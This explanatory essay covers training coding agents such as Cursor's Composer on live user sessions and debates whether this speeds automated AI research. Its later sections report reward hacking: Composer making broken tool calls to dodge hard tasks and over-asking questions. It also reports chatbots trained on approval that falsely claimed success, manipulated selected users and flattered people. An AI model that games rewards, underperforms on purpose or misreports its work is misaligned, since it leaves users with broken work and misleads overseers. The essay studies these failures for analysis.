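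Cursor could enlarge its batches by reusing and reweighting older sessions, but reweighting works especially badly on long ones. Each session's weight is the ratio of the probabilities that the new and old models give to its text:

ρ = Πₜ π_new(yₜ) / π_old(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, each probability is conditional on everything before that token, and Π denotes the product of the ratios for all the tokens. If the new model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1 per cent higher, ρ is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. The session would then count as much as 21,000 sessions with a weight of 1. In practice some probabilities rise and others fall, so the differences partly cancel, but the weights can still become extreme over many thousands of tokens.

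Trainers can skip the reweighting, but old data may then overcorrect the model's behavior. Suppose an earlier checkpoint asked too many questions and users complained. After one update, the model asks about the right number. If the trainers reuse those complaints, the next update will make it ask too few, without any data from the current model to show the mistake. Cursor therefore keeps its data fully or almost fully on-policy.

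Waiting for fresh data wastes computing time. In Composer's simulated training, some machines keep producing attempts while others update the weights, so some attempts come from a slightly outdated model. Dzhulgakov says each training step takes 5 to 15 minutes. Only some of the weights change noticeably in that time, so the engineers send just the differences between versions, which can be about 20 times smaller than the full model. Real-time RL uses the same transfer system but has to wait for users to respond to the current checkpoint. Cassano describes the process as inefficient, with very large steps and processors that sit idle for long periods.

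### An illustrative session

In this example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug that logs users out when they change their password. The reward formula and all the numbers are invented.

The agent searches the project and finds the function that ends all of a user's sessions after a password change. It edits the function to keep the current session active, adds a test, runs the test suite and reports that it has fixed the bug. This takes 30 actions and changes 40 lines. Fifteen minutes later the developer replies that the website now works but the mobile app still logs people out. The agent could have discovered this by searching for other code that ends sessions. An hour after the edit, 34 of the 40 lines are still in the project.

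The training system starts with the fraction of lines that survived, 34/40, or 0.85. A language model classifies the reply as dissatisfied, which subtracts 0.5, so the reward is 0.35. The average reward in the batch is 0.55, 0.20 above this session's. The update therefore makes all 30 actions a little less likely, including the ones that correctly found the cause of the bug.

Other sessions can correct this unfair penalty. Suppose the batch contains 100 similar sessions, and the agent found the cause correctly in all of them. In 40 of them it also searched for related code, and those sessions scored 0.15 above average. In the other 60, including this one, it skipped the search, and those scored 0.10 below average. The table shows the sum of these differences from the average for each decision.

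| Decision | Sessions | Total reward relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of the bug | 100 | 40 × 0.15 − 60 × 0.10 = 0 |
| Searching for related code | 40 | 40 × 0.15 = +6 |
| Skipping that search | 60 | −60 × 0.10 = −6 |

Across the batch, training leaves the likelihood of the correct diagnosis unchanged and makes the search more likely. It reinforces the decision that mattered without anyone pointing it out. This only works because the agent searched in some sessions and not in others. If it had never searched, the batch would have contained no evidence that searching helps. If it had always run the mobile app's tests after searching, training would have given both steps the same credit, even if only one of them was useful.

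### What the test of Composer 1.5 found

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test, which gives different groups of users different versions of a product. The test presumably compared Composer 1.5 before and after real-time RL. Agent edits persisted in the codebase 2.28 per cent more, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3 per cent.

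The post does not say whether the first two changes are relative or in percentage points. The table uses invented starting values to show how the two readings differ.

| Measure | Reported change | Assumed starting value | Result if relative | Result if in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists | +2.28% | 70% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | 10% | 9.7% | 6.9% |
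| Latency | −10.3% | 30 seconds | 26.9 seconds | Does not apply |

The two readings are close for edits but far apart for complaints. Out of 1,000 sessions, the number with a dissatisfied follow-up would fall by about 3 on the first reading and 31 on the second.

The post also leaves out the number of users, the length of the test and the confidence intervals, which would show how much of each change could be due to chance. Cursor probably had enough traffic to measure changes of this size. Detecting a rise from 70 to 71.6 per cent takes about 13,000 sessions in each group, or somewhat more if the same users appear repeatedly, and Cursor may collect that many in a cycle or two. A bigger problem is that Jackson and colleagues do not say how long an edit must survive to count as persisting, what counts as dissatisfaction, or how many training cycles separated the two versions.

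The test is direct evidence that training on user sessions can improve an agent, because Cursor compared versions on live traffic. But it measured what users did and how long they waited, not whether the code was correct. The largest change was in speed, and faster responses alone could reduce complaints. More edits may also stay in the code if the agent attempts only safe ones. Composer did learn to put off risky edits by asking questions, until the engineers changed the reward. The result is therefore only modest evidence that this training makes a model better at programming.

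### Learning more from each reply

A company can get more feedback from a session by scoring its parts separately. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team describes doing this with records of company engineers using a coding agent. The team divided each session into spans, each covering everything the agent did in response to one request, and labelled each span positive, neutral or negative according to the user's reaction. A session with five requests can therefore provide five judgements. Execution errors accounted for 56.6 per cent of the negative reactions and misunderstandings for 21.1 per cent.

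For each positive or negative span S, the method calculates

r(S) = Σₜ [ log π(yₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ) ]

where π is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training. A high r means that training has made the span more likely. The method compares r with z, a running average over recent spans. For a positive span it tries to increase σ(β(r − z)), and for a negative span σ(−β(r − z)). The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply it responds. Because σ levels off at both ends, the model gains little from pushing one span to an extreme. For neutral spans, the model simply learns to imitate the text. The calculation works on stored text from an older model, so this is offline training and has no need for a five-hour release cycle.

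The Qwen team compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates every part of a session regardless of the user's reaction. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of bug-fixing tasks, this method scored 59.8 per cent and ordinary fine-tuning scored 54.2 per cent. On an internal benchmark, the scores were 28.1 and 14.8 per cent. The methods differ mainly in their use of the labels, so the gain is evidence that users' reactions contain useful information beyond the code in the session. The size of the gain is less certain because the team reports the best checkpoint from each method, which favours a method whose scores fluctuate more.

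Discarding the negative spans did not work. In a related experiment, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 41.8 per cent across three versions of SWE-bench, but only 37.2 per cent when those spans were left out. An agent that ends up with the wrong fix may still have searched the project sensibly and written valid code along the way.

Scoring spans still spreads one judgement over everything the agent did for a request. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) narrows it down to individual tokens by using the words of the user's reply. The method calculates how likely the model was to write each token originally, and how likely it would have been if it had already seen the reply:

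log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the request, o is the user's reply, and the y's are the tokens of the model's answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds an explanation, and the user complains. After the model sees the complaint, "yes" remains a reasonable answer but the explanation becomes unlikely. If the probability of the explanation's first token drops from 60 to 5 per cent, the difference is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, and training discourages that token specifically. The method depends on the model understanding the complaint. If a developer writes only "still broken", the model has little information about what went wrong. Cursor used a similar idea to train Composer 2.5, but with hints that its trainers constructed.

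*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a research framework that trains an agent while it is in use. It uses the user message or tool output that follows an action to assess how well the action worked and what the agent should have done differently. A separate server does this work, so the agent can keep answering requests during training.

### What other companies have disclosed

Several companies have discussed training on coding sessions, but few describe a live training loop like Cursor's. The *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers ran early versions of the model inside production coding tools, including Claude Code and Cline, and built training data from the records. This exposed the model to real tools and to exchanges with people, but the data was messy because agents with dozens of tools often made mistaken or redundant calls. The report describes building a dataset,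 not continually updating the model from customers' reactions.

Tencent's Echo method, which trains on users' finished work, also falls short of a live loop for agents. Dong and colleagues present it as an approach for agents in general but tested it only on code completion. With an agent, the user's final version may include requirements that came up along the way, which the agent could not have known at the start.

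Other disclosures show only that a company uses the data. GitHub trains on Microsoft employees' use of Copilot, but the methods it has described in detail are for completions and next edit suggestions, not agent sessions. In May 2026, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model with SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, using the companies' "combined data and training techniques". In the announcement, Cursor did not say whether that data includes user sessions or how the companies would turn them into training signals. Cursor also did not mention real-time RL there, so it is unclear from the announcement whether it used the method for Composer 2.5.

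### When tasks take hours

Cursor's cycle depends on users responding quickly, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours. In an eight-hour day, a developer can judge 48 ten-minute tasks run one after another, but only two four-hour tasks, or ten if five agents work in parallel. Longer tasks also use more tokens per judgement. A billion tokens contain 5,000 judgements if each task uses 200,000 tokens, but only 200 if each uses five million.

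Each judgement may be more informative because the user evaluates a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be "less frequent but also crisper". A developer can more easily tell whether a finished feature works than whether the third of twenty edits was a good idea. But a yes or no contains at most one bit of information, no matter how long the agent worked. Written replies can contain much more, so methods that learn from them should become more valuable as tasks get longer.

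Longer tasks also make credit assignment harder. Composer can handle only 200,000 tokens at once, so when a task exceeds that, it writes a summary of its work and continues from the summary, sometimes repeatedly. In simulated training, the final reward applies to these summaries as well as to the code, so the model learns to write summaries that help it succeed. But if the model leaves an important detail out of a summary in the first hour, the mistake may not show until the fourth, and the only signal for correcting it is a single reward at the end.

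Longer tasks also make it harder to collect fresh data. If a task takes four hours and the cycle takes five, only users who start in the first hour will see the result before the cycle ends. The rest will be judging work by a checkpoint that Cursor is about to replace or has already replaced. Cursor can then either train on older data, which causes problems, or update less often. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that his team was shortening the cycle while it worked out the right training settings, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks got longer.

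This matters for AI research because many research tasks are long. The Composer 2 report notes that developers increasingly ask agents to run lengthy commands, monitor experiments and analyse data. An experiment may run for days before anyone knows whether a change to a model helped, and a negative result doesn't mean the agent did a bad job. Live sessions therefore provide the least frequent feedback on some of the work most useful for automating research.

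The tests Cursor runs before each release will also have to change. In March 2026, Jain wrote that he expected most software development to move to long-running agents within a year, but CursorBench tasks still fit into a single session. He wrote that Cursor's unsolved problems include making grading cheaper and reproducing tasks that rely on outside services. A single run of a test task that takes an agent several hours could also use up most of a five-hour cycle.

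## Four views on whether coding deployment feeds AI research

Cursor and Tencent have shown that companies can improve coding models by training them on real use. Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether this brings automated AI research any closer. Four positions cover most of the disagreement:

- The joined-loop view: deployment and AI research feed each other, because models learn from use in the same kind of work that builds models.
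- The laboratory view: AI companies can automate research with little data from outside users.
- The exception view: coding is unusually easy to learn without deployment, so automated AI research would not quickly produce other abilities.
- The bottleneck view: programming is not what holds research back, so better coding models speed it up only to a limited extent.

The laboratory and exception views each have an author who defends them at length. The joined-loop and bottleneck views combine claims from several authors, none of whom defends either view in full.

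### Deployment and research as one loop

The argument for the joined-loop view has four premises:

1. Human-written data is running out of things to teach strong models about coding, so further progress needs data that improves as the models do.
2. Real use of coding assistants produces such data, including working knowledge that programmers never publish.
3. AI laboratories build models largely by programming, so what a model learns from use also helps it build models.
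4. Laboratories can put each improved model to work quickly.

If all four are true, wider use of coding assistants speeds up AI research, and the better models that result attract more use.

The first premise comes from *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, in which the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that companies have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They also argue that any fixed method of generating artificial data would stop being useful as the model improved, whereas experience, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment, improves as the agent does. Their main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving theorems, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking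 software.

Silver and Sutton also distinguish "human prejudgement" from grounded reward. In prejudgement, an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences. This limits what the model can learn, because it can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. A grounded reward measures the action's consequences. A person can provide one by reporting a consequence, such as whether a cake tasted good. By this standard, a paid labeller who reads two pieces of code and picks one is prejudging them, while a developer who deletes an agent's code because it broke the website provides a grounded reward. Accepting a Tab suggestion is closer to prejudgement, since developers usually do so before they run the code.

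Dong and colleagues, who trained Tencent's completion model on developers' finished code, argue that published text is a small and often biased sample of what people know, because most problem-solving stays inside private projects. In their view, a developer's correction is especially informative because it shows something the model hadn't learned. They expect a model that handles unusual projects better to attract more professional users, whose corrections would improve it further. They suggest that such data could eventually contribute more to a model's abilities than training on public text.

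AI research fits this description well. Papers and released code seldom record why a training run failed or which settings the researchers tried first, but an agent that helped with the run may have a record of both. But the evidence is much narrower than the claim. Tencent's higher acceptance rate came from short completions, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a developer's final code may be a temporary workaround rather than the best solution.

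*AI 2027*, a well-known forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), adds the idea of continual retraining. It imagines a company called OpenBrain that updates its research agent, Agent-2, every day on data that the previous day's version produced. The agent triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress. In the scenario, Agent-2 trains on synthetic data, recordings of paid workers doing long tasks, and a growing collection of video games, coding challenges and research tasks, but not on customers' sessions.

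AlphaProof also learned without customers, using feedback from a proof checker. The case for learning from experience is therefore stronger than the case for learning from deployment. To make the case for deployment, supporters of the joined-loop view have to show that coding models learn something from users that they do not learn from automatic checks.

### The laboratory as its own source of experience

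Supporters of the laboratory view doubt that outside users are necessary. Toner and colleagues mention Tom Davidson as a recent thinker who has described how AI could improve itself in a feedback loop, and Forethought, a research organisation, has published the most detailed version of the argument. It has three premises:

1. AI software improves through two inputs, cognitive labour and computing power for experiments.
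2. Once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement in software increases the supply of cognitive labour.
3. A laboratory can produce the training data it needs, because it can run and test code and can observe its own research.

The conclusion is that AI research could become automated, and possibly keep accelerating, with little data from outside the laboratory.

The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes the first two premises. It also assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more computing power and half from better software. It then holds computing power constant and lets cognitive labour grow in proportion to the level of the software. The simulation treats training data as part of the software, and therefore as something researchers produce, and it does not include the number of people using the product.

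In a separate article on data bottlenecks, Forethought explains why that might be reasonable. Suppose an AI system is bad at working out why training runs fail. An AI company has full access to its own training runs, so it can study the failures and then have AI systems write careful demonstrations, tests and scoring guides, or build environments in which a model can practise. Human experts can help until AI surpasses them. Toner and colleagues report that an employee of a leading AI company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand new environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have built himself.

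Much of this data still comes from deployment, but the users are the laboratory's own researchers. Toner and colleagues note that leading AI companies are much better placed to collect data on AI research than on other industries. The laboratory view is therefore compatible with training on real use, and its supporters deny only that millions of outside programmers would add something essential.

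Forethought expects some difficulties before AI research is automated. Coding data is abundant, but much less data demonstrates good research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and experiments. Skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to carry over to new tasks only to a limited extent. If that continues, companies may have to create training data for most parts of the research process, for example by recording researchers' screens.

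Other difficulties would appear once AI systems began to outperform human researchers. Today's models understand the transformer, the design behind most language models, because they have read millions of posts and programs that discuss or use it. A technique that AI invented would have no such literature, so the next model would understand it less well. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax". Companies would also have to create better data than human experts can supply, which is harder than collecting the experts' work.

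Forethought argues that these difficulties would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because they make every stage harder by roughly the same proportion. Suppose three successive generations of research AI would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months to develop. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each is still faster than the one before. The argument depends on the proportional slowdown staying about the same. If the difficulty of making good data instead doubled with each generation, each would take 12 months and progress would not accelerate.

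### Coding as the exception

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, is willing to suppose that AI companies will automate AI research. He denies that this would quickly lead to general superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people at everything. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He thinks a laboratory cut off from the rest of the economy would produce models that keep scoring better on its tests without becoming much more capable outside it. He argues as follows:

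1. AI systems become good at the things they practise.
2. AI companies lack the data that models would need to practise most kinds of work.
3. Learning more from each example does not help where there are no relevant examples.
4. Simulations cannot supply the missing data.

So most abilities outside coding will arrive only as companies deploy AI throughout the economy and collect data from its work. A company could instead recreate parts of the economy, for example by building factories and recording the workers, but Reed expects that to be slow and expensive too.

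Coding is unusual because a program is text. A public code library contains the finished work, so a model that learns to predict the text also learns to do much of the work. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that replacing the internet as a source of training data for coding models would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. AI companies also have an advantage in coding because they are their own customers. But Reed notes that companies can't yet simply replace software engineers with the best coding agents.

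He gives two reasons for doubting simulations. The first is that AI researchers in a data centre could not tell whether a model was improving at a job they did not understand. The second is more speculative and draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is good depends on the preferences of many people, who reveal them only by choosing. Until the product reaches them, that information doesn't exist anywhere, so even a very intelligent simulator could not reproduce it.

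Reed builds on two other writers. He quotes one of them, Herbie Bradley, who warns against assuming that AI can improve inside a laboratory with "no outside dependencies". Reed also credits Bradley with the point that deploying AI may change which tasks the economy needs done. A laboratory could then find that it had prepared its models for tasks that were no longer the useful ones.

The other writer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts more weight on how models learn than on where the data is. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes companies that build environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. If AI were close to learning as people do, he argues, there would be little point in teaching these skills one at a time. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he compares today's agents, which can pass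 only written notes from one session to the next, to a line of saxophone students. Each student plays briefly and leaves notes for the next, who has never touched the instrument. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees with Patel that this inability to keep learning is a major obstacle.

Patel is optimistic about what would happen once AI systems could learn as humans do. In an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, he describes a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which copies of an AI system do different jobs throughout the economy and share what they learn. In a passage quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he adds that this could happen even if researchers found no better algorithms. Reed and Patel both see deployment as a source of new abilities, but a laboratory that invented a humanlike learning method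 would remove Patel's main obstacle but not Reed's. Reed doubts that a laboratory could even identify the best learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

Forethought replies that learning methods carry over to new domains much better than trained models do. For example, the same learning method can master both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess plays Go badly. AI researchers could therefore develop a very efficient learning method inside a data centre, using code, mathematics and whatever real tasks were available, and then apply it to other work. Forethought expects collecting the necessary data to take only a few months. The two sides disagree about whether the problems in a laboratory are varied enough to reveal which learning method will work elsewhere. The transformer is evidence for Forethought's view, since researchers developed it for text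 and it also works for sound and images. But those fields already had large collections of data, and Reed's argument concerns work for which almost no data exists.

Reed's essay also contains evidence against treating coding as a complete exception. To show that test scores can mislead, he notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the bug fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench. If automatic checks miss that much of what programmers want, coding models may still have something to learn from real users, as the joined-loop view requires. Reed does not draw this conclusion, and the maintainers were not ordinary users. A laboratory could also get similar judgements from its own engineers.

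### Programming as a minor constraint

The bottleneck view does not depend on where coding models get their skill. Toner and colleagues describe versions of it, without endorsing any of them, in their account of the disagreements at a July 2025 workshop on automated AI research. Some of its support comes from people who otherwise expect rapid progress. Its premises are:

1. AI research needs programming, good judgement about what to try, computing power, and time for experiments to run.
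2. More of one of these cannot fully make up for a shortage of another.
3. Coding models mainly add programming.

Better coding models would therefore speed up research until the other inputs became the limit, after which further improvements in coding would make little difference.

A rule from computer science known as Amdahl's law shows how strong this effect can be. If programming takes up a fraction f of the time that research needs, and a coding model makes it s times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

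1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Training on users' sessions could improve a coding agent a great deal and still hardly affect the pace of research. If programming takes up 40 per cent of research time and an agent does it ten times as fast as a person, research as a whole becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.56, times as fast. Even instant programming would raise this only to 1.67. If the training then makes the agent 20 per cent faster, so that it programs 12 times as fast as a person, research becomes 1.58 times as fast, a further gain of about 1 per cent.

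Automating more of the work would raise f, but Toner and colleagues also describe an "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Judgement may be among the last parts to be automated. Even in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at designing and carrying out experiments, but its research taste matches only the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists.

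Experiments also take time, and each one often depends on the result of the last. A project with 20 experiments in sequence, each taking one day to program and five days to run, lasts 120 days. Instant programming would shorten it only to 100 days.

Computing power could be an even tighter limit. Forethought accepts that some new algorithms pay off only when companies train larger models on more data. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. If fixed computing power made algorithmic progress half as fast, the yield would fall from 1.6 doublings to 0.8, and progress would slow down. Forethought thinks this could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion, but it does not think a shortage of data would.

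The weakest premise is that these inputs cannot replace one another. Good programming saves computing power. If an agent rewrites a training program so that it runs twice as fast, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. If an agent finds a bug before a five-day run starts, the laboratory avoids wasting those five days. Toner and colleagues list finding such efficiency gains among the ordinary tasks of research engineers. The numerical examples above leave these effects out, so they understate what a very good programmer could do. But there is a limit to how efficient a program can become, and faster code does not help researchers decide which experiments are worth running.

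### Where the views disagree

The table shows how the four views differ on the three links between use and research.

| View | Usage improves coding models | Better coding models speed AI research | Faster research produces better coding models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined loop | Yes, and more so as human-written data runs out | Yes, because AI research is largely programming | Yes, and better models attract more users to learn from |
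| Laboratory | Possibly, but a laboratory can do without outside users | Yes, and AI could eventually do all of the research | Yes, possibly at an accelerating pace |
| Exception | Yes, but coding depends on it less than other work does | Yes, at least for the sake of argument | Yes, but most abilities outside coding have to wait for deployment |
| Bottleneck | Possibly, but it matters little for research | Only until judgement, computing power or time becomes the limit | Yes, but each round may add less than the last |

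Some of these views are compatible. A person could believe that laboratories will automate AI research without outside users, and also that the resulting systems will run a company poorly until they have practised. But the joined-loop and laboratory views differ on whether having many outside users gives a company an important advantage in automating research.

Progress in coding alone can't settle these disagreements. Toner and colleagues found that people who expect fast progress see each newly automated task as a step towards automating the rest, while those who expect slow progress see it as a sign that the easy tasks are running out. Four narrower factual questions separate the views better.

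If developers' reactions mostly reflect speed, mood or convenience, training on them could make a model more pleasant to use without making it a better programmer. That would weaken the joined-loop view most, because it depends on those reactions being a source of knowledge.

Even a reliable signal might add little to what models already learn in simulated environments. To find out, a company would need to compare models given the same amount of further training on either real sessions or simulated tasks. The laboratory view would gain support if real sessions gave no advantage, while a large advantage would extend Reed's argument about the limits of simulation to coding itself.

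The companies with the most users may not have the most useful records. Sessions in which people build and train AI models are probably a small share of all coding sessions, and many take place inside competing laboratories. Outside deployment adds little if a laboratory's own sessions are enough for training, but if they are too few or too similar, a company with permission to train on other people's research sessions would have an advantage.

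The remaining question is how well skills learned from ordinary programming transfer to research. Even if debugging skill carries over to training runs, as the joined-loop view expects, the agent may be no better at noticing that an experiment tests the wrong hypothesis. If transfer stops there, the value of coding deployment for AI research depends on how much of that research is programming and how far good programming can make up for scarce computing power and judgement.

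## Whether user approval is a sound training signal

On the joined-loop view, developers' reactions teach a model what good software is. A company can record whether developers accept an edit, whether they keep it, and whether they complain. Developers want software that works correctly, that colleagues can change without breaking, and that attackers can't get into. Training increases whatever is rewarded, so a gap between the recorded reactions and the software developers want tends to widen as training continues.

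### Acceptance, persistence and complaints

Acceptance is the earliest sign of user approval and the least informative, because developers often accept code before running it or treat it as a rough draft. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied experienced programmers using Cursor and similar tools in early 2025. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's outputs, and most still reported making major changes to clean up its code (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

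Persistence filters out code that the developer soon throws away, but code can also survive simply because nobody has looked at it since. A faulty function in a neglected part of a project may last for years. A developer may also delete sound code within a week because a customer cancelled the feature.

Complaints cover only the problems a developer has noticed and bothered to write down. Some developers give up on a tool without complaining, and others complain that it missed a requirement they forgot to mention.

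All three measures can be favourable for bad code. Suppose the checkout page of an online shop sometimes crashes, and the developer asks an agent to fix it. The agent writes:

```python
def place_order(order):
    try:
        database.save(order)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return "Thank you for your order"
```

The program tries to save the order, and if anything goes wrong, the line `pass` makes it ignore the error and carry on. The page stops crashing, so the developer accepts and keeps the edit. But the crashes happened because the database was sometimes unavailable. Customers now see a thank-you message even when the shop fails to save their orders, and the developer may find out only when those customers ask where their parcels are. A better edit would have logged the error and told the customer that the order had failed. At first, that would have looked like a less complete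 fix, because some customers would still have seen an error message.

### Composer's two reward hacks

Cursor found two reward hacks in Composer, and in both the model increased its reward by avoiding work that might have earned it a bad score.

Composer has to write each tool call in a form that the software can process. Cursor's training system originally discarded every example with an invalid call. This looks like a harmless way to clean data, but it gave the model a way out of difficult tasks. Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the chance of success is p. A genuine attempt has an expected reward of

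p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A broken call contributes 0 because the system discards the example, so it is a better choice than a genuine attempt when p is below one half. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Broken calls probably became more likely because the other responses to hard tasks lost probability, as happens with silence in Tab's training. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a genuine attempt is better whenever p is above zero.

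In the other hack, Composer learned to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, so asking a question let it avoid the penalty for writing bad code. The engineers couldn't simply penalise questions, because an agent ought to ask when a request is ambiguous. A sound reward would favour asking up to some point and penalise it beyond that. Because of a quirk that Jackson and colleagues do not explain, Cursor's reward never began to penalise asking, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The engineers were monitoring that share, noticed the drop, and changed the reward function to stabilise it.

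An agent can inflate its persistence rate, the share of its edits that survive, by asking questions instead of attempting hard requests. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are easy and 40 are hard, and edits survive 90 per cent of the time on easy requests and 50 per cent of the time on hard ones. An agent that attempts every request produces 74 surviving edits, a persistence rate of 74 per cent. An agent that attempts only the easy requests produces 54, a rate of 90 per cent, but its users have 20 fewer edits worth keeping.

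### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in production, because a fault at any stage between recording a session and calculating the reward can become a loophole. But they argue that it is also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the scorer reveals the cheating. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack works like a bug report on the training system.

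Evidence from simulated training supports part of this argument. Cassano, Cursor's research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that a model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake environment and then try tricks that raise its reward there. Real sessions give the model no fake environment to detect, and a trick that passes an automated test won't satisfy a developer whose website still crashes. But Jackson and colleagues make their claim only for rewards that capture what users want, and the reward failed to do so in both of Composer's hacks. Composer had real users in both cases, and engineers still had to correct the reward.

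Whether users deter a shortcut depends on how soon they find out about it. Let g be the extra reward that a shortcut earns over careful work, perhaps because it is faster or looks more complete. Let L be the reward it loses if the user discovers the defect in time, and q the probability of that discovery. Training favours the shortcut when

g > qL

If g is 0.05 and L is 1, users have to catch the defect more than 5 per cent of the time to deter it. They will almost always notice a page that still crashes. But suppose a hidden defect takes 30 days on average to come to light and is equally likely to do so at any moment. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, and the chance that the defect appears by then is 1 − e^(−1/720), or about 0.14 per cent. The company would have to wait a day and a half for the chance to reach 5 per cent.

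Cursor's argument is therefore convincing for crashes and misunderstood requests, which users notice immediately, but weak for lost orders and security holes. It is also weak for some of the errors that matter most in AI research. For example, if an agent accidentally includes test examples in a model's training data, the test score rises, and a researcher hoping for a higher score is likely to be pleased.

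### Chatbots trained on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest conversations, with another model playing the users. In one setting, the user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A coding agent could similarly mislead a developer who doesn't read the test log by reporting that all tests pass.

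The researchers then used a separate model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The false claims stopped, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. In a simulated therapy setting, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2 per cent of users who rewarded it and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model. Because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward such behaviour, the experiments show that it can emerge but not how common it would be.

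OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

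Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it sided with the users over these testers. It completed the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted having "focused too much on short-term feedback".

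The A/B test was badly suited to catching this failure because it relied on the same kind of reaction as the new reward. Cursor's test of Composer 1.5 has a similar weakness, because the reactions it measured are probably close to those the training rewarded.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot with rewards for helpfulness, safety and user approval, which they measured by the heart emoji that users attach to about one reply in a thousand. In a live test, giving approval a light weight in training brought 9.7 per cent more hearts, and a heavy weight brought 28 per cent more. Both weightings lowered the model's safety scores by similar amounts, but the heavy one reduced helpfulness more. Too much training on this signal also taught the model to end replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

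Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, compared many training signals for Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. In simulated conversations, rewarding users' agreement raised the predicted return rate, but users wrote less and revealed less about themselves. Rewarding long messages encouraged users to dwell on their distress. A weighted mixture of 26 signals avoided both problems. In a live A/B test, a model trained on a similar mixture brought more users back and improved signs of progress in their conversations.

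Combining several imperfect signals can therefore limit the flaws of each, which suggests that a coding company should not rely on acceptance or complaints alone. But the training method also mattered. Zhu and colleagues got good results by having the model generate several answers, scoring them and training it to prefer the best. When they used the same mixture of signals as the reward for on-policy reinforcement learning, the assistant's turns grew from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. They concluded that a reward that is safe for choosing among a model's existing answers can be unsafe for on-policy training, which is the method Cursor uses.

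The danger that training on user approval will reward flattery is probably smaller for coding agents than for chatbots, because users quickly notice when a program doesn't run but may never find out that personal advice was bad. For coding agents, the risk is greatest when running the code reveals little about whether it is correct.

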